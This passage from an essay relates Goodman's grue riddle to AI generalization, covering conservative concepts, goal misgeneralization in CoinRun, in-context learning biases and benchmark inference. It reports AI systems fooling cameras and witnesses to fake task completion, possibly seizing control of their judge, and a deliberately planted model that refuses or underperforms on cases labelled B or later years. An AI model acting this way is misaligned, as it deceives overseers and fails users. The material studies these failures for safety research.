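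He does not think his requirement is enough on its own, because a crude general rule with a long list of exceptions can also use only measurable quantities. He therefore counts a theory's length as well. His working assumption is that shorter theories are preferable, and he tests it by checking whether it selects the theories that scientists broadly agree on. He does not argue that shorter theories are more likely to make true predictions, which he regards as Hume's question.

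## Burritos and a narrow boundary around safe examples

A preference for short descriptions is riskier in a machine that makes new members of a kind than in one that only recognises them. A machine that recognises burritos classifies what cooks serve, but one that makes burritos can pick anything its rule allows, including things no cook would serve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI safety researcher, therefore proposed that an AI should learn rules that are narrow as well as simple. He set out the idea in *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety.

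An early suggestion for giving an AI good goals was to train it on smiling faces as examples of what it should bring about. Yudkowsky worried that the AI would learn the simplest rule that separates smiling faces from everything else in its training. Microscopic smiley faces might fit that rule too, and an AI could make far more of them than of smiling people. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives a more everyday example. An AI that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects might respond to a request for screwdrivers by making extremely tiny ones, because they are cheap to make.

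### The sixth burrito

Suppose the designers show an AI five burritos and five other things, then ask it for a sixth burrito. None of the ten items contains poison, so the AI can separate the two groups without adding "and not poisonous" to its rule. The designers could show the AI a burrito laced with botulinum toxin and say that it does not count. But the AI might still allow ricin, and if they added an example with ricin, it might still allow radioactive iodine.

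Yudkowsky wanted a method that didn't require the designers to think of every poison. He proposed that the AI look for a fairly simple rule that covers the five burritos and as little else as possible, which he called a conservative concept. All five burritos are safe, so a narrow enough rule might exclude poisons that nobody has listed. The rule can't be as narrow as "these five arrangements of molecules", because then the AI could never make a sixth burrito.

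He also wanted the rule to be about the causes of the AI's images, not the images themselves. Two burritos can look identical to a camera although only one is poisonous, so no rule about images can tell them apart. A rule about images would also accept a photograph of a burrito held up to the lens. Taylor and colleagues describe an AI that has to put a sandwich in a room. It gets all the right observations without a sandwich by showing the camera a printed picture, putting a rock of the right weight on the scales and tricking a human witness.

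For this part of the proposal too, someone must first choose which cause of an image the rule is about, because the chain of causes includes the burrito, the light it reflects and the person who decided to photograph it. The AI's model of the world must also represent the difference that matters. If it describes burritos only by shape, weight and temperature, a poisoned burrito and an otherwise identical harmless one count as the same cause, so no boundary can separate them.

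Yudkowsky applied the same idea to methods. A conservative AI would buy ingredients and cook them, as people do, rather than build a burrito with microscopic machines. If an unusual step looked much better, it could flag the step for a person to check. He did not regard this as a full solution. Even a narrow rule might cover a few dangerous things, and a powerful AI searching for the cheapest or fastest burrito might find them.

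### What 3, 5, 13 and 19 have in common

Yudkowsky explained conservative concepts with a guessing game. Someone has a kind of number in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. The simple rule "odd" fits these examples. "Odd from 3 to 19" is also simple but narrower, and "prime from 3 to 19" is slightly more complicated and narrower still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is as narrow as possible but not simple.

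To find out how much the examples contribute, we can first remove every preference between rules. Suppose any set of numbers from 1 to 20 is an allowed rule. A rule that fits the positive examples 3, 5, 13 and 19 must contain those four numbers and can include or leave out each of the other sixteen, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules fit. Each of the sixteen, such as 7, is in exactly half of these rules, and only the four examples are in all of them. Adding the negative examples 4 and 14 reduces the rules to 16,384, but each of the remaining fourteen numbers is still in half of them, and only the four positive examples are in all of them. An AI that made only what every fitting rule accepts could therefore only copy the burritos it had seen.

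Now suppose the designers allow only three rules. The last column shows what happens if we swap 7 and 8 in every rule.

| Number | Odd | Odd from 3 to 19 | Prime from 3 to 19 | Rules that accept it | After exchanging 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | yes | yes | no | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | yes | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | no | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | no | no | no | 0 | 3 |

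Under the original rules, 7 looks like a safe choice and 9 a doubtful one. After the exchange, 8 has the perfect score and 7 has none. Yet the new rules fit all seven of Yudkowsky's examples just as well, and the two bounded rules are as narrow as before, with nine and seven members. The fact that a rule covers little is therefore no reason to prefer 7 to 8.

Which rules are simpler depends on the order in which the learner counts. Most people would say that simplicity favors the ordinary rules, because the exchanged ones need an exception for 7 and 8. But if the learner counted 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 7, 9, then "every other number, starting from 1" would give it 1, 3, 5, 8 and 9, and it would need an exception to describe the odd numbers. This is a small case of the swaps in Titelbaum's proof. An engineer can and should give an AI the ordinary order, but that decision comes before the examples.

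Even with ordinary arithmetic, someone has to decide how much extra complexity a narrower rule is worth, because the examples don't determine that. The rule "from 3 to 19, with a remainder of 3 or 5 when divided by 8" covers only 3, 5, 11, 13 and 19. It is narrower than the rule about primes and not very complicated, and it rejects 7, which the other three rules accept. Whether a learner chooses this rule, the primes or the odd numbers depends on how it weighs simplicity against narrowness.

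A commenter on Yudkowsky's article suggested that he was only describing a classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives, which are things it accepts that don't belong. But a learner can count false positives only among labelled examples. "Odd" correctly rejects 4, 14 and 28, so it has no false positives, and the penalty gives no reason to replace it with "odd from 3 to 19". Yudkowsky replied that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about. The AI then lacks the information to tell what they meant and has to stay close to what they showed it.

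### Safe until a date

An example modelled on Goodman's emeroses shows that "close" has the same problem. For every safe burrito that someone could make from time *t* onwards, imagine a copy with a drop of toxin in it. The intended rule accepts safe burritos made at any time, while a rival rule accepts safe burritos made before *t* and only the poisoned copies from then on. Both rules cover the five examples, and because the copies match the safe burritos one for one, both cover the same number of other things. The rival is therefore as narrow as the intended rule, but an AI following it would serve customers poisoned burritos from *t* onwards.

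Safe burritos made after *t* differ from the examples in their date, so the rival rule can't be rejected just because its later burritos contain something that none of the examples contained. As with the strawberry photographs, someone has to say which differences count. People find this choice easy because they know what toxins do to people and that the date has no effect, but neither fact is in the five examples.

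Taylor and colleagues wanted rules "neither maximally small nor maximally simple" that match people's intuitions about caution. They were unsure whether conservative concepts are a natural kind, that is, whether a single idea lies behind those intuitions.

### Asking when the rules disagree

Taylor and colleagues also suggested defining the conservative concept as the cases that are unambiguously positive, which doesn't require a measure of narrowness. If someone supplies a shortlist of plausible rules, the AI makes only what every rule accepts and asks a person about cases where the rules disagree. With the three number rules, it would accept 7, 11 and 17, reject 4 and ask about 9. This is the most defensible part of Yudkowsky's proposal because it needs only a list of rules and doesn't require trading simplicity against narrowness.

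A related and well-studied method is "knows what it knows" learning, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh described in 2008. The learner answers only when all the remaining rules agree. Otherwise it asks for the right answer and discards every rule that got it wrong. Each question removes at least one rule, so a learner with three rules asks at most two questions. A learner that starts with all 65,536 rules has to ask about each of the sixteen other numbers, because the answer for one number gives no information about the rest. Taylor and colleagues note that efficient methods of this kind exist only for simple sets of rules.

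If the rival rule about poison is on the shortlist, no burrito made after *t* satisfies every rule, so the AI has to ask a person. When the person approves a safe burrito the next day, the AI can discard that rule, but not another version whose date is a day later. A list that contained all these versions would make the AI ask about a burrito every day forever, so the designers have to leave them off.

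Asking is also only useful if the AI asks about the right things. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* describes a system that spends its first week asking its programmers about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether the human-shaped things it is meant to care for need brains, the programmers have lost interest. People can easily see which question matters most, but the system needs some way to rank them.

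Yudkowsky made a related point with an old story about a network trained to spot tanks in photographs. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all the others on cloudy ones, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* imagines this network showing its user random patterns of medium brightness and asking whether they are tanks. The user says no each time, and the network concludes that tanks require very bright sunshine. Its questions are a sensible way to find where the brightness rule ends, but it never considers a second rule. Yudkowsky wanted a learner to notice that the user could have meant something other than brightness.

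If the intended distinction is missing from the shortlist, the rules can all agree and still be wrong. Suppose the person playing the number game had in mind the rule about remainders of 3 and 5. The three listed rules all accept 7, so the learner would wrongly accept it without asking. Similarly, if every rule on the list is about shape, filling and temperature, they all accept a burrito with ricin in it, and the learner doesn't ask about it. Taylor and colleagues say the guarantees hold only if one of the rules is correct.

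*Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (2026) shows that a learner can become nearly certain of a wrong rule before finding the right one. In one run, the true rule was "multiples of 4", and the learner asked about the numbers it expected to be most informative. After learning that 64 and 32 belonged, it gave "power of 2" a probability that rounded to 1.00. It then asked about 22 and 77, which both rules exclude. It switched to "divisible by 4" only after asking about 36 and learning that it belonged. A second learner, which preferred to ask about numbers it expected to belong, had settled on the right rule after three questions. Both recovered because "divisible by 4" was a rule they could consider.

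### Maximally likely to be a burrito

In a comment on Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016) suggested an approach he found more natural, in which the AI keeps a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and makes the thing most likely to be a burrito. An AI that instead made the most burrito-like thing according to one rule could end up with an extreme case.

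If the three number rules are equally likely, 7 has a probability of 1, 9 has 2/3, 21 has 1/3 and 4 has 0. The AI would choose 7, or another number that all three rules accept. After 7 and 8 are swapped, it would choose 8. If all 65,536 rules are equally likely, every new number has a probability of 1/2, and the AI does best by copying one of the examples. The distribution over rules therefore has to be chosen first, and Christiano said that his approach depends on having a good one, as he thought Yudkowsky's did.

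Yudkowsky was not convinced that the two approaches are equivalent. Suppose the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale. The AI may be unsure how fresh a burrito has to be, so it becomes more certain as freshness increases and keeps going to some strange extreme. A rule under which burritos can be too fresh would stop it, but only if that rule has enough weight in the distribution. He also imagined an AI that learns how people judge burritos and then builds a weird object whose appearance makes them absolutely certain that it is a burrito. He allowed that Christiano's method might turn out to be a way of being conservative, given enough imagination about possible meanings.

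These replies mostly describe distributions that leave out a relevant possibility. If every meaning the AI gives any weight to allows ricin, the poisoned burrito can count as a burrito with probability 1, and the AI has no doubt to act on.

In a second comment a few days later, Christiano (2016) said he felt hopeless about getting an AI to extend "burrito" to new cases in the intended way from examples alone. He was more optimistic if there is a judge, meaning a process that people can actually run to determine whether something is a burrito. The AI then only has to avoid mistakes about what the judge would decide. The judge doesn't need to check every burrito. If it checks 1% of them and uses fifty times the resources on each that the AI used to make it, checking increases the total resources needed by only half.

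Christiano's second task avoids much of Goodman's problem, since the judge can evaluate burritos made after *t* and nobody has to infer the verdict from earlier ones. The judge's designers must choose the predicates instead. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the AI took control of the judge's output, or used a poison that the judge's builders had never heard of. Christiano agreed that building a good enough judge would take several large research advances.

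### A penalty on volume

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, tried to turn Yudkowsky's "as little else as possible" into something a computer could minimise. An ordinary classifier that separates cats from dogs labels every possible image as one or the other, even a picture of a teapot. Turner wanted a classifier that labels most of the space of possible images "unknown". Training would minimise the sum of the errors on the examples, the complexity of the classifier and a penalty that grows with the share of the space assigned to known classes. If more examples of a class arrived outside its boundary, the errors would outweigh the penalty and the boundary would expand.

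This gives narrowness a definite meaning only after someone has chosen the measurements. Suppose burritos can be up to 10 cm across and 25 cm long. All the examples are 6 to 7 cm across and 18 to 21 cm long, and the penalty on complexity limits the rule to one measurement.

| Rule | Share of the space, using width | Share of the space, using area of the cut end |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 cm across | 10% | 13% |
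| 18 to 21 cm long | 12% | 12% |

For the same burritos, the first rule is narrower if the designers record the width, and the second is narrower if they record the area of the cut end, which grows with the square of the width. Carnap encountered this difficulty with lengths and their squares.

Nobody can go through all possible photographs to measure such a share, so Turner suggested training a network to compress each photograph into a much shorter list of numbers and measuring volume in the space of those lists. The network's training then determines which differences between photographs affect the volume. If the numbers record a burrito's colour and shape but nothing about toxins, a safe burrito and a poisoned one that looks the same will have the same list, and shrinking the boundary cannot separate them.

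### Letting new data suggest the rules

The three proposals so far take their rules or measurements as given. Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of the company Aligned AI, has worked on how a learner could find the candidate rules itself. He calls the general task concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly to situations where the features that defined it no longer occur together.

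In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview with the researcher Daniel Filan, Armstrong describes training an AI on pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad", so the expression and the word distinguish the two groups equally well. Then the AI meets smiling faces marked "sad". Armstrong wants it to detect that the two features no longer match and to produce two candidates for what it was supposed to learn.

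The learner can tell from the new pictures, even without labels, which of its many possible rules are worth distinguishing. In another of Armstrong's examples, each picture shows two handwritten digits, one above the other, and in training both are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also predict the label. If the new pictures combine a zero with a one, the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit", but other candidates become useful if the pictures combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another.

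This is a real improvement on a fixed list, but it relies on the AI encountering examples that distinguish the candidates. If looking right and being safe coincide in every burrito the AI encounters, it has no reason to form a separate candidate for each. Before *t*, "green" and "grue" coincide in the same way in everyone's data, labelled or not.

Filan raised a version of Goodman's objection. The public record of Bitcoin transactions gets longer nearly every day, so the world is always entering a state that no training example covered. Suppose an AI knows that a man has always wanted a higher bank balance. One extrapolation is that he always will, and another is that he will want a lower balance once the record reaches some greater length. Armstrong had suggested combining rival extrapolations cautiously, but these two are exact opposites after that point, so no outcome is good on both.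 Averaging them gives an AI with no preference between a higher and a lower balance.

Armstrong answered that without evidence for such a reversal, an AI should ignore "grue and bleen" cases, as people do in empirical questions. He justified this preference partly by simplicity, but more by the fact that other human values do not suddenly reverse and that people, if asked, would say they don't want theirs to. He was willing to have programmers write the preference in by hand. That is a sensible way to build a machine, and it concedes Goodman's point, because the AI gets its preference for "green" from people who already have it.

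Armstrong thinks that coming up with the right candidate is harder for an AI than choosing between candidates. Once an AI is unsure whether to make people happy or make videos of happy people, it can ask someone or try to satisfy both, and most of the problem is solved.

### Tests with two candidates

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in a simple platform game. In training, the coin that earned the reward was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the rewards equally well. Their program then explored fifty levels with coins in other places, without receiving any rewards. It produced two candidate goals and showed a person one picture for each. The person picked the coin.

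| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Pursues both candidate goals, asks nobody | 65.4% |
| Pursues the goal the person picked | 71.7% |

One yes-or-no answer helped a lot here because the program had already narrowed the possible goals to two, one of which was right. The cautious agent in the third row gained about half as much without any answer.

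*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method works for images and text. The method trains two classifiers that must both fit the labelled examples. It then finds the unlabelled examples on which the two already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently about those, leaving them free to agree on the rest. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a similar method, developed independently at about the same time, which also learns several rules and uses a few extra labels to pick one.

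One of their tests used photographs of water birds and land birds, and in most of the training photographs the background matched the type of bird. Ordinary training gave 84.7% accuracy on the type of bird, but only 51.1% on the worst combination of bird and background. With the new method, one classifier reached 92.8% on birds and 70.9% on the worst combination, and the other reached 90.7% on backgrounds. The researchers used the correct answers to decide which classifier had learned which feature.

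Daniels and colleagues also had to tell the program the minimum rate at which the two rules would disagree on new photographs. The figures above are for a setting of 50%. At 10%, accuracy on the worst combination fell to 53.9%, hardly better than with ordinary training. In other tests, the 50% setting did badly when the true rate was lower. The program can estimate the rate by checking how well different settings fit, but they chose the cutoff for that check by looking at the right answers.

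Another test comes close to Yudkowsky's distinction between images and causes. In it, sensors report whether a diamond is still in its vault. The sensors are always right in the trusted examples, but someone may have tampered with them in the others. Daniels and colleagues had the program assume the diamond was gone wherever its two rules disagreed, so it accepted only cases that both rules accepted. It scored within one percentage point of the best existing method. On a second set of examples, made of short stories, it beat the basic methods but not the best one.

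The researchers hoped that the boundaries of human concepts run through regions with few examples, and they designed the method to look for such boundaries. The method therefore depends on human concepts matching natural properties, in roughly Lewis's sense. They report that it does not always work, because the two classifiers can learn to disagree over some unrelated feature while both still fit the labels.

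### When the right rule is not on the list

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when a list of candidate rules contains no good rule. They pointed out that choosing afterwards cannot fix this, since a person can only pick from the rules on the list. They also proved that variety alone does not ensure that the list includes a good rule.

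Four new photographs are enough to illustrate the proof. Suppose the right answer for all four is yes. One wrong rule answers no to all of them, and six others each answer yes to exactly two. Any two of these seven rules agree on at most two photographs, so the list is very varied. But no rule gets more than two answers right, which is the number expected from tossing a coin. In general, there can be nearly twice as many such rules as new items, and the best of them may still do no better than chance.

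In practice such methods often do much better, and Benoit and colleagues traced this to the network that people start from. Its structure and earlier training make it likely to find features that people also care about. Replacing the best network with the second-best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and the best network for one set of photographs was not the best for another. Longer lists of rules did not make up for a worse network. With one method and the bird photographs, accuracy on the worst combination was 57.1% with either two rules or five.

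More recent systems get their candidates from language models, which are trained on a great deal of human writing and so tend to categorize things as people do. The program in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) prompts a language model for the most plausible readings of an ambiguous question. It instructs the model to merge any two readings that would lead to the same answer, so that the user isn't asked about distinctions that don't affect it. A model trained on text about food poisoning is likely to propose "safe to eat" as part of what a person means by "burrito", which no analysis of five burritos would.

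*Masked IRL* (2025) uses language to narrow down what a person wants from a robot. In its tests, the person's preference depended on the robot's distance from a table, a laptop or a human. An instruction such as "table" does not specify whether the robot should stay close or keep away. A language model therefore used a demonstration to work out the full instruction, and it was correct 76.4% of the time. The resulting system had an average win rate 21.4% higher than a baseline trained on the vague instructions. The researchers had supplied the three distances, so a person who cared about the robot's speed could not have added it.

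A learner might notice that its list of hypotheses is too short. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) studies this with a game in which a hidden machine labels positions on a line. In 40% of games, the machine uses a single boundary, and any exception is a misreported label. In 25%, it gives one label to a block of positions and the other to everything on either side, which no single boundary can reproduce. A player who starts by assuming a single boundary has to judge whether a surprising label is a mistake or a sign that the assumption is wrong.

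The player in that game gets surprising labels to learn from, but a learner that has seen only safe burritos, and whose rules all classify the poisoned one as safe, gets no such label until somebody has eaten it.

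## A game agent and a language model given examples that fit two rules

We can find out which of two rules a learner follows by giving it examples that fit both equally well, then testing it on cases where the rules give different answers. Researchers did this in 2021 with an agent that plays a video game, and in 2023 with language models that sort short texts. Both kinds of system are now out of date, but researchers have since repeated parts of the experiments on newer systems.

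### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and gradually changes to earn more reward. Their best-known experiment, first released in 2021, used CoinRun, the platform game in which Armstrong and colleagues later tested their own method. The agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin, the only thing that earns points. It trained on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, as in the later test.

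For the test, the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a skilled agent can do more harm.

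The reward was correct throughout, but it gave the agent no reason to prefer "get the coin" to "go right". The layouts of the levels varied a lot, but that didn't help because the coin was always in the same place.

The training levels that fit "go right" also fit "go to the wall". To tell the two rules apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent walked through it and kept going all 114 times it got there. But the agent's network also contains a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and hardly changed when the coin was visible. The two parts had therefore generalized differently from the same levels, one to going right and the other to reaching the wall, and neither to getting the coin.

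The agent did much better when the coin was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels, and increasing that share helped further. In a similar experiment, an agent was trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner. The agents kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, even though "go to the corner" no longer fitted every training maze.

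In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it went by colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects that combined one of four shapes with one of three colours. Some agents trained on a single object and others on two in succession. Each agent then had to choose between pairs of objects, including unfamiliar ones. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem. The preference evidently depends on the shapes, colours and training used, so one experiment can't establish whether such networks generally choose by colour or shape.

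Brown and Young also gave each object a single score for each agent. For about 90% of the pairs they had held back, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Agents trained on one object and then another still favored features of the first. An agent's preference therefore came partly from its earlier training, as the toddlers' preference for shape did.

### Searching for levels where the goals differ

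In CoinRun, people had to add the informative levels by hand. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied training methods that look for such levels automatically. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible score minus the agent's score. A second program, the adversary, picks levels on which the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. The method is called minimax regret because it aims to make the largest regret as small as possible.

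Suppose there are 1,000 levels, the coin is away from the end in only one of them, and getting the coin scores 1. Compare two agents:

| Agent | Average score | Largest regret on any level |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right and never makes a mistake | 0.999 | 1 |
| Always goes for the coin but fails 0.5% of the time | 0.995 | 0.005 |

Ordinary training optimises for a high average score, so it favours the first agent. Minimax regret favours the second, because an adversary would keep choosing the one level where the first agent fails.

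Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved general versions of both halves of this comparison. If levels that separate the goals are rare enough, an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still come close to the best possible average. But an agent whose regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible is also within that margin of the best score on any mixture of the levels the adversary can choose from.

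The researchers tested this in three maze games, varying the share of training levels that separated the two goals:

- **Cheese in the corner.** With ordinary training, agents went to the corner instead of the cheese until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares.
- **Cheese on a dish.** Ordinary training already succeeded when the cheese and the dish were apart in about 1% of the levels. Some regret-based methods needed fewer.
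- **Keys and chests.** Only opening chests earned points, but agents learned to collect more keys than they could use. Ordinary training again needed about 10%. The most flexible regret-based method did even worse when it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own attempts.

When the researchers gave that flexible method the exact best scores, it succeeded in all three games, even when the goals differed in only one level in 100,000. In practice, people rarely know those scores, and having to estimate them is the method's main weakness.

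The method also requires that the trainers can generate levels that separate the goals and that the reward is correct in those levels. When no training level separated the goals, the method succeeded only if the adversary could edit levels into ones that did.

Goodman's emeralds fail the first condition, because nobody can examine a stone before *t* if nobody examines it until after *t*. A programmer could simulate such a stone, but would need the answer to the riddle to decide whether to make it green or blue.

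### Positive reviews and exclamation marks

A language model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to the network. This is called in-context learning. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave models sixteen examples in which either of two features could predict the label. For example, eight reviews labelled 1 were positive and ended in an exclamation mark, and eight labelled 0 were negative and ended in a full stop. The models then labelled 1,200 texts in which the features disagreed, such as positive reviews that ended in a full stop.

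The researchers tested two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since withdrawn: davinci, the base model, and text-davinci-002, which was trained further to follow instructions. The table shows how often each model used the first of the two features.

| The two features | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment or final punctuation | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Sentiment or type of review (film or other) | 56.1% | 92.4% |
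| Whether one sentence follows from another, or the source of the text | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| The answer to a question, or a superficial feature such as length (average) | 38.2% | 73.4% |
| Whether a comment is toxic, or another feature (average) | 45.8% | 45.9% |

In the third and fourth rows, the two models had opposite preferences. The method was the same for both, so the difference came from their training. Si and colleagues suggest that the second model's training to follow instructions may have included similar tasks.

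They then tried to make the models use the other feature. The next table shows how often text-davinci-002 used the intended feature instead of sentiment.

| Change to the prompt | Punctuation | Length | Type of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 1.4% | 7.6% |
| Eight of the sixteen examples contradict sentiment | 2.0% | 23.9% | 99.3% |
| Meaningful labels, such as "short" and "long" | 3.4% | 72.3% | 99.5% |
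| An instruction that states the rule | about 15% | 18.9% | 98.9% |
| An explanation after each example | 49.5% | 57.4% | 73.6% |

Every change worked well for the type of review, but none did for punctuation. Even explanations that pointed out the punctuation mark in each example only brought the model to about 50%, which means it favoured neither feature.

The second row of that table matters most for the riddle. A single negative review with the label 1 is enough to refute the sentiment rule. The model was given eight examples that broke the rule and still went by sentiment 98% of the time when the alternative was punctuation. Its preference for sentiment therefore outweighed evidence against the rule, beyond just deciding between rules that fitted the examples.

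### Newer models

*The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o. In one, a green cube was called a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and the model had to name a yellow cube. The models usually generalized by shape, especially when given photographs. When given written descriptions, they tended to favour whichever feature was mentioned first. "Colour red and shape cube" and "shape cube and colour red" are true of the same objects, but they led to different generalizations.

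Another test gave the models three objects of the same shape and colour as examples of one category. When the objects were described in words, Claude and GPT-4o rejected every new object that matched the examples only in shape or only in colour. This is the kind of narrow rule Yudkowsky wanted for burritos, although nobody had asked the models to be cautious.

Newer models can also fail to learn from examples that go against their tendencies. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) reversed the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews, for instance, were labeled negative. Eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) never learned the reversed meanings. Larger models may differ, since earlier work that Si and colleagues cite found that the ability to learn reversed labels appears as models get larger.

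The closest recent repetition is *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), which tested open models that take both images and text. Its images combined two or three objects, such as a picture of one object with the name of another written across it. Qwen3.5-9B chose the written word 12.0% of the time when asked which option best described the image. An instruction to focus on the text raised this to 98.5%. When given five examples in which the written word was always the right answer, the model chose the word 2.5% of the time.

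When asked to explain the examples, the models identified the rule about text at least 74% of the time, but they did not apply it consistently. So instructions have become much more effective since GPT-3, but examples are still a poor way to change which features these models use.

Instructions also failed for some features. Qwen3.5-9B chose the background object over the one in front 47.1% of the time without help and 63.2% with the best instruction. Gavrikov and colleagues found that the model's internal description of an image contained this distinction only in a form that was hard to read out. When they trained a small set of extra inputs to change that description, the figure rose to 97.3%. The model could not follow the rule reliably until it could represent the feature in a usable form. McCarthy's robot would have the same difficulty if its hypothesis language left out something it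 needed.

How a learner generalizes also depends on how it receives its examples. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models the same information either in the prompt or through further training. Overall, the models generalized more flexibly from the prompt.

### How close this comes to grue

The coin levels and the reviews have the same basic structure as Goodman's riddle, because two rules fit every training example and the learner's inductive bias determined which one it followed on new examples.

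But none of these rules is as strange as "grue". "Coin", "right", "positive" and "exclamation mark" are all familiar terms with long records of use, so Goodman's theory of entrenchment gives no basis for choosing between them, just as it gives none for choosing between "strawberry" and "fruit". The experimenters also knew both rules in advance and could make an example that separated them at any time, whereas no emerald examined before *t* can separate "green" from "grue".

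An example that separates two rules still fits many others. A coin in the middle of a level counts against "go right", but it fits both "get the coin" and "get the coin until *t*, then go right". People can make separating examples only for rules they have thought of, and a trained system may generalize along a dimension that nobody considered.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a language model whose preferences were much more like "grue". They first trained a small model to imitate two characters. Alice correctly answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. The model then imitated each about half the time. Next, they rewarded it for correct answers, using only questions labelled A. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40%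 to 63%, but fell from 40% to zero when the same questions were labelled B.

Every rewarded answer fitted both "answer correctly" and "answer correctly if the label is A, and otherwise refuse". The second rule has the same two-part form as "grue". In a later experiment the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 tasks did not fix its performance on the 2027 tasks. Each correction dealt with one year and left the next uncorrected, as if a supporter of "grue" kept moving the date.

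The experiment shows that a network can follow a rule of this form, and that rewarding correct behaviour on the early cases can strengthen the rule instead of removing it. The researchers planted these preferences, though, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary training produces them.

### What a test score predicts

People who evaluate AI systems also have to generalize from examples. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and its users want to know how a system will do on other tasks. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) applies Goodman's riddle to this generalization.

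Suppose a model does well on legal questions that come with all the texts needed to answer them. Its score fits the description "good at legal reasoning", but also "good at answering legal questions from supplied texts" and "good at recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources". These descriptions predict the same results on every question in the test, but different results on a lawyer's request that requires finding the current law. Adding more questions of the same sort to the test would not show which description is right.

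Reynolds proposes that evaluators state exactly which unobserved cases a claim covers, then look for evidence about the differences that could defeat it. The proposal is not meant to solve the riddle in general. Evaluators can test cases from the intended use, vary a suspicious feature on purpose, draw on background knowledge, or repeat the test with a new system or at a new site. Vendors skipped this step when they advertised legal research tools as free of invented content because the tools searched reliable databases. Magesh and colleagues later found invented content in the answers to more than 17% of queries for products from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

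Two sound studies can also give a false prediction when someone combines them. Suppose one study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores write fewer defective legal drafts, and another measures how many defective drafts lawyers catch. The lawyers catch every invented citation but never notice when a draft omits an important case. For every 100 drafts, the results are:

| System | Drafts that omit a case | Drafts with an invented citation | Defective drafts after review |
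|---|---|---|---|
| Higher benchmark score | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Lower benchmark score | 3 | 27 | 3 |

The lawyers catch 29 of the 40 defective drafts, or 72.5%. Applying that average to each system predicts about 3 defective drafts for the first and 8 for the second, which reverses the true order. The mistake comes from projecting "defective draft", a predicate that covers two kinds of defect the lawyers catch at very different rates.

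A law firm can avoid much of this by checking finished memos on a sample of its own requests. That can support using the system for similar requests, without settling whether the model is good at legal reasoning in general. But the sample comes from before the firm starts to rely on the system. Reynolds suggests testing on a later batch of cases, or deciding in advance which changes will require a new test. A later batch can show that results from the spring held up in the summer, but expecting them to hold up in the autumn is another projection.

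## A language model trained on old bird names

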